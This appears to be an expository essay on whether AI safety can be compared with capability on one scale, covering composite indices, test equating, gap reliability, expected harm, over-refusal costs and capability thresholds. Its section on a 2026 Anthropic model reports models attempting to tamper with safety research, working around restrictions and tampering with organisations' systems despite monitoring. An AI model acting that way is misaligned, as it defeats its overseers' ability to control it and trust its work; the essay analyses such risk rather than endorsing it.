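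Narrower safety properties are more plausibly one thing. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a factor analysis of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and finds that a single dimension dominates. It explains this by suggesting that models refuse different kinds of harm through a largely shared mechanism. An evaluator could reasonably use this result to justify putting "refusal of harmful requests" on one axis, but it is not evidence about truthfulness or over-refusal.

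### Safety as a composite index

A safety score may be useful even if safety isn't a single trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which is used to check newborn babies and adds up 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total is useful because a problem with any of the five signs can mean that the baby needs help. The signs needn't correlate, because the total isn't meant to detect one hidden property that causes them all.

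Safety could work in the same way. A company might want a model that refuses to help with weapons, tells the truth and resists planted instructions, whether or not these traits are correlated. Low correlations between tests of the three wouldn't mean the tests were badly designed. Desai and colleagues make this point about their own results, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* makes it about agent tests.

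But an index of unrelated parts needs a justification for its weights. Most sets of weights would rank models similarly if the tests all measured one trait equally well, but when the tests disagree, the weights can decide the result. By weighting the three agent tests differently, an evaluator could give Llama-3.1-8B any safety score from 0.04 to 0.89. If a model's capability score lies between its lowest and highest safety scores, the weights determine whether its safety appears to be ahead of its capability or behind it. If all its safety scores are below its capability score, safety will appear to be behind under any set of weights, although a different scale or harder items could change that.

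Equal weights need justifying too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar tests measure. An average that includes both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench counts much the same behaviour twice.

One way to justify the weights is by how bad each kind of failure is in a particular use. Suppose a service built on model A receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and 50,000 harmless ones that look harmful. The original version of A would help with 500 of the harmful requests and refuse 15,000 of the harmless ones. The stricter version would help with 300 harmful requests and refuse 25,000 harmless ones.

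Being stricter therefore prevents 200 harmful replies but causes 10,000 unnecessary refusals. It is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is more than 50 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Most people would probably agree that helping someone build a weapon is that much worse, but not that telling a rude joke is. The threshold would be higher than 50 for a service that receives fewer harmful requests.

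An index with weights like these could help the company choose a version of A for that service. It couldn't show how safe A is in general, because another service would need other weights. The company also couldn't use it to predict how A would behave on kinds of safety that the index leaves out, because the index isn't based on the assumption that a common trait connects its parts. And two models with the same total could fail in quite different ways, just as two babies with the same Apgar score may need different treatment.

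The claim that A's safety lags behind its capability would also come to mean that a weighted sum of particular failures is lower than a score for general skill. The company could reverse that result by changing its view of how bad an unnecessary refusal is. It would learn more about what to fix from a report that A refuses 50% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones.

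## Standardising and linking two different tests

Testing organisations have developed several ways to compare results from different exams. These methods are the most promising way to repair P1, the premise that safety and capability scores share a unit and a zero. The weakest show where a model stands relative to other models, and the strongest makes scores on two tests interchangeable.

### Standing among other models

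The simplest method is the z-score, which Ren and colleagues used. It is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the group's average.

Suppose models A and B belong to a panel that averages 0.80 on capability and 0.65 on safety, with a standard deviation of 0.10 on each test.

| | Capability z | Safety z | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.60) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
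| B (0.75, 0.75) | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

Compared with the panel, A does better on capability than on safety, and B does the reverse. Test makers give students this kind of comparison by putting all the tests in a set on similar scales, which Moses calls battery scaling. Students can then see their relative strengths and weaknesses, but scores on different tests aren't interchangeable.

Z-scores can't show that safety lags capability across the field. The average z-score on any test is zero, so the average gap between two tests is zero too. If every model's safety score fell by 0.30, the panel's average would fall by the same amount and no z-score would change. Percentiles have the same limitation, because the average model is near the 50th percentile on both tests.

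Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how to use relative scores carefully. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, and the domain versions do the same for a single field. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses these scores to compare Anthropic's models in each domain with their general level. But Epoch AI scales every domain to the general index, so it warns that the scores don't show whether maths and software skills have improved at the same rate as general capability. A safety index scaled the same way couldn't show whether safety had kept pace with general capability either.

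A's gap also depends on which models are in the panel. Among leading models that average 0.92 on capability and 0.55 on safety, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10, A's z-scores would be −1.0 for capability and 0.5 for safety. Its gap would change from 1.5 to −1.5.

Looking only at the most capable models makes safety seem to lag behind capability, which is the usual direction of the gap. If capability and safety scores are linearly related with a correlation of 0.6, models two standard deviations above the mean on capability will average only 1.2 above it on safety, an apparent lag of 0.8. Selecting models two standard deviations above the mean on safety would instead make capability seem to lag by 0.8.

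If scores are standardised against a fixed panel, such as the models of 2024, later models can average above or below zero. But the unit is then the spread of scores among the 2024 models. Suppose those models had a standard deviation of 0.10 on capability and 0.20 on safety, and the average score on both tests rose by 0.20 by 2026. The 2026 models would average 2 on capability and 1 on safety. Safety would seem to have improved half as fast, only because the 2024 models differed more in safety.

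### Human baselines and other reference points

Another remedy is to choose fixed reference points. Min–max scaling, which Shanghai AI Lab used for its capability axis, sets the weakest model tested at 0 and the strongest at 1. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, sets one model, Kimi K2.7, at 0 and counts ten points per logit. These choices are harmless when comparing models on one test, but a zero gap between a model's scores on two tests would mean only that the model was in the same relative position between each test's reference points.

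The result again depends on which humans are chosen when human scores are the reference, though they look less arbitrary. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places nine human tiers, from average people to committees of experts, alongside AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, skilled generalists score 0.22, domain experts 0.812 and the best model 0.946. The model's score is 4.3 times the generalists' and 1.2 times the experts'.

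A human baseline can give strange results on a safety test. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, experts score 0.433 and the best model scores 0.809. Subtracting each score from 1, so that higher means safer, gives 0.567 for the experts and 0.191 for the model, which makes the model about a third as "safe" as a chemist. Chemists also have dangerous knowledge, but their employers rely on their training, motives and the law to prevent misuse.

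Human baselines support claims about order without assuming a common unit. For example, an evaluator could report that a model outperforms experts on a capability test but only average people on a safety test. However, expert performance doesn't represent the same level of ability on every test. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Because no single ranking fits both patterns, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four separate skill axes.

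### Equating, concordance and prediction

In 1997 the US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government, whether a single scale could link existing state and commercial school tests to each other and to NAEP, the national assessment. Supporters of a proposed national test said only a new test could make results comparable, while opponents hoped to link the existing tests statistically. The council's committee concluded that one scale for all the tests wasn't feasible.

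Linking is the general term for relating scores on one test to scores on another. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) draws on classifications by Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn, and Moses draws on a later one by Paul Holland and Neil Dorans. These classifications use slightly different terms, but all treat equating as the strictest form of linking.

| Link | Typical use | What it allows |
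|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of one exam, built to the same plan | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | A long and a short test of the same subject | A common scale, with different margins of error |
| Concordance | Similar exams, such as the SAT and the ACT | Matching scores that have the same percentile in one group |
| Prediction | Any two tests that one group has taken | A best guess at one score from the other |

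Only equating would fully repair P1. Moses gives six conditions for it, and a safety–capability pair fails most of them.

| Condition for equating | A safety test and a capability test |
|---|---|
| Both measure the same construct | Fail, unless the safety test is really a capability test |
| Both have the same testing conditions | Usually fail, since many safety tests include an adversary |
| Both are highly and equally reliable | Could pass, with enough items |
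| Equity: test-takers have no reason to prefer one test | Fail, since A's developer would choose the capability test |
| Symmetry: converting a score there and back returns the original | Pass, if the analyst matches percentiles |
| Invariance: the conversion is the same in every group | Probably fail, since developers train for safety differently |

The first condition is decisive. If a safety test measured the same construct as a capability test, an evaluator could equate the two, but would have to give up P4, the premise that the safety score measures something other than capability. Dorans et al. (2014) explain in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* that equating allows each test to combine several skills, provided the total scores measure the same combination.

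Sources disagree somewhat about whether linked tests need equal reliability, the consistency of a test's scores. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* regards equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. The National Research Council gives a practical reason to want it: a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because luck is more likely to raise the score. The developer of a weak model would have the same incentive.

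Invariance across groups fails even for exams that are much more alike than safety and capability benchmarks. According to Moses, the conversion between SAT and ACT totals differs for men and women, largely because mathematics makes up half of the SAT total and a quarter of the ACT total. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) provides measures of how much a conversion varies between groups. For AI models, the variation could be large. Suppose one developer's models average 0.80 on capability and 0.90 on safety, while another's average 0.80 and 0.50. A capability score of 0.80 would correspond to a safety score of 0.90 for the first developer's models and 0.50 for the second's.

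Concordance has less strict requirements. If the group contains only A and B, the higher capability score, 0.90, matches the higher safety score, 0.75, and the lower capability score, 0.75, matches the lower safety score, 0.60. A's safety score of 0.60 then converts to 0.75 on the capability scale, which is 0.15 below its actual capability score. B's safety score of 0.75 converts to 0.90, which is 0.15 above its actual capability score. The two gaps sum to zero, as they do with z-scores.

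Matching percentiles is reasonable when the tests have a similar purpose. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, sets a threshold of 12 ECI points. To check its results on two other capability scales, it uses the values at the same percentile of its data: 94.7 points on Arena, which rates models from head-to-head votes, and 5.0 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

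But percentile matching works mechanically on any two lists of numbers, including random ones. Dorans therefore recommends concordances only for tests with a correlation ρ of at least 0.866. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other, because the reduction is

1 − √(1 − ρ²)

If Ren and colleagues' rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones, knowing a model's capability would reduce the uncertainty about its ETHICS score (ρ = 0.82) by 43% and about its Discrim-Eval score (ρ = 0.33) by 6%. Safety tests may not be similar enough to link to each other, either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks across 18 models. At that correlation, knowing a model's score on one benchmark would reduce the uncertainty about its score on another by about 2%.

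Links between school tests can be rough and short-lived. The National Research Council describes a study that linked four states' mathematics tests to NAEP's. Even within the same subject, the 95% interval for a student's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. Links also go out of date when schools start to teach to one of the tests. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state's own test than on NAEP. A link between a safety test and a capability test could go out of date in the same way if developers began training models for one of them.

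Prediction makes no claim that the tests measure the same thing, so it suits a safety–capability pair better. In the first panel above, suppose the correlation is 0.5. The predicted safety score for a model with A's capability is

0.65 + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.70

Model A scores 0.60 on safety, so it is less safe than models of its capability usually are. This comparison accounts for the tendency of very capable models to be closer to average on safety. However, the prediction can't be reversed, because a capability score of 0.90 predicts a safety score of 0.70, but a safety score of 0.70 predicts a capability score of only 0.825. The models' differences from their predicted scores also average zero across the panel, so prediction can identify an unusually unsafe model but can't show whether the models as a group are unsafe.

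### How Epoch AI links capability benchmarks

Epoch AI's index is an example of successful linking. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single item in the two-parameter formula, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, and each model a single capability value, C. Because the same models take many of the benchmarks, their scales can be linked. This overlap is much easier to arrange with AI models than with people, who can rarely answer every item (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2025).

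The current version of the index estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity and includes a 90% interval for each model. Epoch AI gives expected scores on two benchmarks, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 14 points |
| 145 | 49% | 48% | 1 point |
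| 150 | 59% | 72% | −13 points |

Judged by raw scores, a model that improved from 140 to 150 would go from seeming better at machine learning to seeming better at puzzles, but only because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply. On the linked scale, its performance on both tests would match its general level throughout.

This works because the method assumes that a single number, C, determines how well a model does on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this isn't strictly true and assumes it for simplicity. It's a fair approximation for capability, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. There are exceptions. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a test with images.

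Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the pattern. Models might have one deep ability that helps with everything, or developers might be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, the common scale is less secure, because a change in developers' priorities could break it.

When the assumption holds, gaps on the scale are informative because the scores being compared are estimates of the same C. For example, Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been 8 ECI points behind the best closed models on average. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and amounts to about four months of progress.

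Even so, equal steps in ECI may not be equal steps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in theory, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it.

Small samples also make it hard to link two tests, even two versions of the same test. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven models' results on two versions of METR's test. A doubling of the time horizon on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one (95% interval about 2.0 to 2.6). By the paper's estimate, detecting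 a 10% departure from a one-to-one relationship would take roughly 23 to 31 models with results on both versions.

An analyst could add safety benchmarks to Epoch AI's fit, but the formula would treat each safety score as evidence about the model's capability, C. A benchmark such as ETHICS might fit fairly well, and a gap between a model's ethics score and its ECI would then be a departure from the usual pattern. A benchmark with little relation to capability would fit badly, and the resulting scale would not help compare its scores with capability scores.

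### The reliability of a gap

The gap between two scores combines the errors of both, whatever the scale. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. Suppose an analyst standardises a capability score and a safety score so that each has a variance of 1. Their reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, their correlation is ρ, and their errors are unrelated.

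The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2 − 2ρ. The error variance is (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂). Subtracting the second from the first leaves the variance from real differences, r₁ + r₂ − 2ρ. Dividing that by the total variance, and writing r for the average of the two reliabilities, gives

reliability of the gap = (r − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

| Average reliability of the two scores | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
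|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If two standardised scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and their correlation is 0.8, half the variance in the difference between them is measurement error, compared with 10% for each score alone. This is because subtraction removes what the two scores share but keeps the errors from both.

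With both reliabilities at 0.90, the typical error in a gap is √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations, whatever the correlation. The table therefore does not show that correlation makes gaps less accurate. A higher correlation only means that models' true gaps differ less. A's standardised gap of 1.5 would be more than three times the typical error, so chance would be a poor explanation for it. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, defend differences between pretest and posttest scores in a related way. They argue that the case against these differences rests on misleading assumptions about the values that go into such formulas.

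Even a reliable gap may have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 0.20 to every model's safety score would reduce A's raw gap from 0.30 to 0.10 without changing the gap's reliability.

### Diagnosing learning disability from a gap

For decades, American schools diagnosed a specific learning disability when a child's achievement, in reading for example, was well below what the child's IQ suggested. IQ and achievement tests typically have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the scores look comparable. A child with an IQ of 115 and a reading score of 95 has a 20-point gap.

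Critics thought the gap between scores was too noisy for decisions about individual children. Schulte and Borich's *Considerations in the use of difference scores to identify learning-disabled children* notes that differences generally contain more error than single scores and examines the resulting misclassifications. Caruso, Witkiewitz and colleagues recount that several authors advised disregarding difference scores or treating them with great caution.

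Critics also said that the method labels too many children with high IQs and average achievement as learning disabled, which *Test of the definition of learning disability* investigated in 473 children. This is partly the selection effect from the z-score example. If IQ and reading scores correlate at 0.6, children with an IQ of 130 will average 118 in reading, so a 12-point gap is normal for them. Meanwhile, a child who scores 80 on both tests has no gap and might get no help.

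One answer was to compare each child's achievement with a predicted score. Shepard's *An Evaluation of the Regression Discrepancy Method* describes a version that predicts achievement from ability, grade and sex, then identifies the 10% of children at each ability level who are furthest below their prediction. This removes the bias against children with high IQs, but it identifies 10% of children however well the whole population reads. Similarly, a standardised safety gap would single out some models even if all of them were safe.

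Defenders have a good conceptual argument. If a learning disability is achievement that lags behind ability for no other known reason, measuring the lag follows from the definition, as Shepard observes of the regression method. Some of the noise could also be reduced. Caruso and Witkiewitz (2002) worked on raising the reliability of ability–achievement gaps by reweighting the parts of a test battery.

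But better reliability couldn't show that the gap identified the children who needed a different kind of teaching. Reading researchers found that the gap didn't reliably separate poor readers from normal ones, while tests of language skills did. Under a 2004 federal law, schools no longer had to establish a gap and could instead give children extra teaching and watch how they responded. Restori, Katz and Lee report in *A Critique of the IQ/Achievement Discrepancy Model for Identifying Specific Learning Disabilities* that most school psychologists kept using the gap.

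The closest equivalent to the new approach in AI is an intervention claim. A developer who suspects that A's safety training is inadequate can give A more of it and measure what changes.

### High correlation, low correlation and a common outcome

The reliability formula and Epoch AI's index together suggest a problem with subtracting a safety score from a capability score. The difference is mostly noise if the two scores correlate strongly, and meaningless if they don't, because they then have no common scale.

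The first half of the dilemma is too strong. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gap between them is 0.50 when their average reliability is 0.90, but 0.95 when their average reliability is 0.99. Evaluators can reach high reliability more easily with AI models than with children, because a model can answer thousands of items without getting tired. Using a different judge or attacker might still change the results, and adding items wouldn't fix that.

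The second half assumes that scores can share a scale only by measuring the same thing. That is true of equating, but an outcome that depends on both can also relate unlike quantities, like the exchange rate that Bond and Lang's work suggested. A car's speed and the strength of its brakes have different units, and no amount of speed equals an amount of braking. They still jointly determine how far the car travels before it stops:

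stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car moving at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. If the driver can see only 60 metres ahead, the brakes are too weak for the speed. Slowing to 26 metres per second would fix this, and so would fitting brakes that slow the car by 7.5 metres per second every second. The calculation doesn't depend on whether faster cars tend to have better brakes.

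"The brakes lag behind the engine" is therefore a sensible claim about this car, even though P1 is false of speed and braking. The claim depends on a formula for the stopping distance and a limit on that distance. For AI, the obvious outcome to use is expected harm, but neither a capability benchmark nor a safety benchmark provides the formula or the limit.

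## What balance between safety and capability could mean

Suppose researchers solved every measurement problem and found that model A had 0.90 units of capability and 0.60 units of safety. The claim that A's safety lags would still need P5, the premise that equal levels are the right target. A shared unit doesn't establish that premise. A household can measure its spending on food and on smoke alarms in dollars, but that doesn't mean it should spend the same on both.

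Defining balance as equal scores also has strange implications. A model that scores 0.20 on both safety and capability would be balanced, and so would one that scores 0.95 on both, though the stronger model's rare failures might do far more damage. A model that scores 0.75 on capability and 0.95 on safety would be unbalanced, and its developer could balance it by making it less safe. To judge which of these models is acceptable, we need to know what people want safety and capability for.

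### Units and values

People who call safety and capability "incommensurable" may mean that the two scales share no unit, or that no unit can express how much each is worth. Either can be true without the other. Petrol is measured in litres and electricity in kilowatt-hours, but a driver can value both by what they add to the cost of a trip. Time at work and time with a sick friend are both measured in hours, but there may be no unit for what each is worth. P1 concerns the first meaning and P5 the second.

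The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no cardinal unit can represent the value of both. She calls them incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Chang argues that incommensurable things can still be comparable. Giving money to Oxfam may be morally better than spending it on a car, even if no unit measures the value of both. It needn't be better "by 2.34 units", as Chang notes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection.

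A comparison needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. Apples and oranges, for example, can be compared as protection against scurvy, and oranges are better. The claim that "safety lags behind capability" doesn't include a covering consideration. Developers and customers usually choose between models rather than between safety and capability in the abstract, and Chang points out that particular options can be comparable even when the abstract values behind them aren't.

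Some choices may stay hard even then. A customer might think that neither A nor B is better overall, because A is more useful and B is safer. But the two may not be equal either. If they were, a slightly more capable version of A would have to be better than B, and the customer may not believe that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A leaderboard that merges two scores into one number can't represent this relation, since even the smallest gain breaks a tie.

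The encyclopedia also describes a stronger relation, which the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Someone who thinks that preventing catastrophes trumps usefulness should want a minimum level of safety and would have no reason to want equality between safety and capability.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is a natural covering consideration for safety and capability. A simple model of it is

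expected harm = uses × failure rate × harm per failure

If the safety score is the share of uses in which the model behaves safely, the failure rate is 1 minus that score. Capability mainly affects the harm per failure, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

Suppose people use a model a million times a year, it fails in 1% of uses, and the average failure does $100 of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. Its successor is more capable, and the average failure now does $1,000 of damage. To keep the expected harm at $1 million, the failure rate has to fall to 0.1%. The table compares this family of models with another that starts with a much higher failure rate.

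| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 60% to 80% | 60% to 80% |
| Safety score | 99% to 99.9% | 70% to 90% |
| Failures per million uses | 10,000 to 1,000 | 300,000 to 100,000 |
| Damage per failure | $100 to $1,000 | $100 to $1,000 |
| Expected harm | $1 million to $1 million | $30 million to $100 million |
| Verdict if both scores should rise equally | Safety lags by 19.1 points | Balanced |

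The equal-rate rule of the AI-45° Law gives the wrong result for both families. The first family fails, although its developer made exactly the improvement needed. To pass, its safety score would have had to rise by 20 points, which would take it above 100%. The second family passes, even though the expected harm more than tripled. Its safety scores are also 10 points above its capability scores throughout, so comparing levels would not reveal the problem either.

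Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe a scale that suits this calculation better than percentage points. A system that succeeds with probability p has k "nines of reliability", where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If the number of uses multiplied by the harm per failure grows tenfold, the safety success rate has to gain one nine to keep expected harm constant. The first family gained one nine, while the second gained about half of one, from 0.52 nines to 1.

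Measuring safety in nines still doesn't make the diagonal a line of balance, because the safety gain required depends on how fast the damage per failure grows. If the average failure had become only twice as harmful, the second family's expected harm would have fallen by a third. An analyst who doesn't know how much the damage per failure grew can still report the break-even point. With uses unchanged, the second family's expected harm rose only if the damage per failure more than tripled. People who know how the model is used can then debate how likely that is.

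Constant harm isn't necessarily the right target. If $30 million a year was already too much, the second family's developer would have to reduce it.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The failure rate has to cover the same uses that the formula counts. A benchmark of harmful requests can't on its own give the failure rate for all uses, because most real requests are harmless. The analyst could count only harmful requests, but attackers reuse methods that work, which pushes the real failure rate above the measured one.

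The formula is also wrong if the remaining failures are worse than the ones a developer fixed. Suppose that 9,000 of the first family's original 10,000 failures did $10 of damage each and the other 1,000 did $910 each, so that the average is still $100. If the developer eliminated all 9,000 minor failures and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall tenfold but the expected harm would fall by only 9%.

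The number of uses may also change. Customers give more work to a more capable model, and perhaps also to one they believe is safe. If the first family's successor were used five times as often, its expected harm would be $5 million despite its lower failure rate.

Adding up damage assumes that failures don't make each other worse and that people can recover from them. A thousand hospitals losing their records on one day is worse than a thousand such losses spread over ten years. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk by the ability to cope with an accident, and that ability could be zero if people lost control of a powerful system. They also write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but they call the equation "notional" and say the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. A dollar figure from the formula here deserves the same caution.

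Converting every harm into dollars raises the problem of values again, because a death, a leaked medical record and a rigged election may have no common unit. Chang argues that expected-utility theory and cost–benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics if values are incommensurable. An evaluator can avoid some of this problem by calculating each kind of harm separately, but would then no longer have a single total.

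Finally, the formula leaves out benefits. A model that nobody uses or that refuses to do anything has an expected harm of zero. Capability can also prevent harm by making accidents less likely. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to weigh its expected harm against its benefits.

### A better-aligned model with a higher risk

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had made a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as apparently the best aligned it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. A chart of safety against capability would show improvement on both axes, yet Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

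Anthropic reached that judgement by considering separately how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action, such as tampering with safety research, and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. The model was better at working around restrictions than its predecessors, and people gave it more autonomy. These changes could outweigh an improvement in alignment. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Anthropic's analogy that a careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients will follow the experienced guide up a harder mountain.

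Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". But the company raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic later attributed its assessment to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A risk estimate can rise because assessors have become less certain, which a gap between two benchmark scores would not show.

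These ratings are a developer's judgements about its own models, and the categories are broad. They show that better alignment and higher risk can coexist, but not how much either changed.

### Comparisons that hold up

Several comparisons of safety and capability work without a common unit or a belief in equality.

| Comparison | What it can show | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | One model is better on both tests, or riskier on both | Clear differences in the same direction on each test |
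| Before and after | What one change did to one model | The same tests both times, with repeated runs |
| Safety adjusted for capability | A model is safer or less safe than others of its capability | Many models, and a stable relationship between the scores |
| Capability threshold | A model needs stronger safeguards than it has | A threat scenario, a test of full capability and a stated limit on risk |
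| Hazardous capability × willingness | How much dangerous help a model gives | Both measurements on the same kind of request |

Whether dominance is good depends on the covering consideration. A customer choosing a product will prefer a model that is both more capable and safer, but as the two families of models show, that model could still cause more harm. Concordia AI's Risk Pareto Frontier instead treats a model as riskier when it is more capable and less safe, as A is compared with B. A fails 40% of the time and B fails 25%, so with equal use A causes more harm unless its average failure does less than 62.5% as much damage as B's. That seems unlikely, since A is more capable. This comparison doesn't show that A is too dangerous to release or that B is safe enough.

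Before-and-after tests are the best way to learn whether a safety method works, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend them. Researchers should measure how much the method improves its safety metric and how it affects general capability. A finding of no capability loss is easy to overstate. If a model scores 90% on a 500-item capability test both before and after the change, and chance affects the two runs independently, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3.7 points either way, so the method could still have lowered capability by three points. Comparing the results item by item usually narrows the interval, because both runs use the same questions.

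### Differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika developed the standard that Ren and colleagues later applied to safety benchmarks. They argue that improving a safety metric doesn't necessarily make people safer, because the method used to improve it may also make the model more capable, which can help or harm. They call such side effects capabilities externalities. For example, training a model to satisfy users can make it more capable because users prefer smarter models.

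They therefore want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability "or, so to speak, improve a safety-capabilities ratio". The goal is for safety to improve more than it would have by default. They call this improving safety "differentially", a word they borrow from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Taken literally, a ratio needs a meaningful zero on both scales. It doesn't need a common unit, because "the ratio rose" means that safety grew by a larger proportion than capability:

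S₂/S₁ > C₂/C₁

Changing the unit of either scale doesn't affect the percentage growth in safety or capability, but moving a scale's zero point can change which grew more. Suppose A's safety score rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and its capability score rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Safety grew by 8.3% and capability by 6.7%, so the ratio of safety to capability rose. If the capability test has four options per question, correcting for guessing moves the zero point to the chance score of 0.25 and changes the capability scores to 0.87 and 0.95. Capability then grew by 9.2%, so the ratio fell.

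Hendrycks and Mazeika's practical advice doesn't depend on that calculation. In the clearest case, a method raises safety and leaves capability unchanged, so the direction of change is enough to show differential progress. If both scores rise, researchers also need to estimate how much safety would have improved anyway, which they can do using other models. In the panel used earlier, a model with 0.10 more capability typically had 0.05 more safety. If a new training method raises A's capability by 0.04 and its safety by 0.10, the usual pattern accounts for 0.02 of the safety gain and leaves 0.08 as differential progress. This estimate subtracts one change in safety from another, so it requires equal steps on the safety scale, but safety and capability don't need a shared unit.

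Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to recognise that an input is unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate classifiers are generally better at this. One method in their chart raised accuracy without making the classifier better at detecting anomalies than expected for its accuracy, but the chart also shows that researchers can improve anomaly detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

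The phrase "by default" is the weak point, because a model could be safer than is usual for its capability and still be dangerous. A researcher could also make the result look better by choosing a comparison group whose safety rises slowly with capability.

Some researchers object that studying long-term safety problems requires more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capability, since that work is hardly neglected. This is a sensible division of work. It doesn't imply that capability gains are bad, and Hendrycks and Mazeika explicitly reject a "safety vs. capabilities" framing.

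### Safeguards that depend on capability

Many developers already relate safety to capability through thresholds rather than by subtracting one from the other. Their frontier safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in 9 of 12 published policies. A developer describes how a model could contribute to a severe harm, works out which abilities that would require, and tests for them. In OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold requires safeguards even during development.

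A hypothetical rule might require any model that scores above 0.85 on a test of dangerous capability to score at least 0.95 on a test of its safeguards. If the scores in the running example came from those tests, A would fail the rule, while B would fall below the capability threshold and face no requirement. The rule compares each score only with a cut-off on its own scale, so rescaling either test's scores and cut-off together would not change the results.

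With a threshold, unlike a diagonal, extra capability creates no new requirement until the model reaches the threshold. At that point, a small gain in capability may require the developer to improve safeguards a great deal. This makes sense if a model becomes dangerous mainly when it can complete every step of some task, though danger may grow more gradually than the rule implies.

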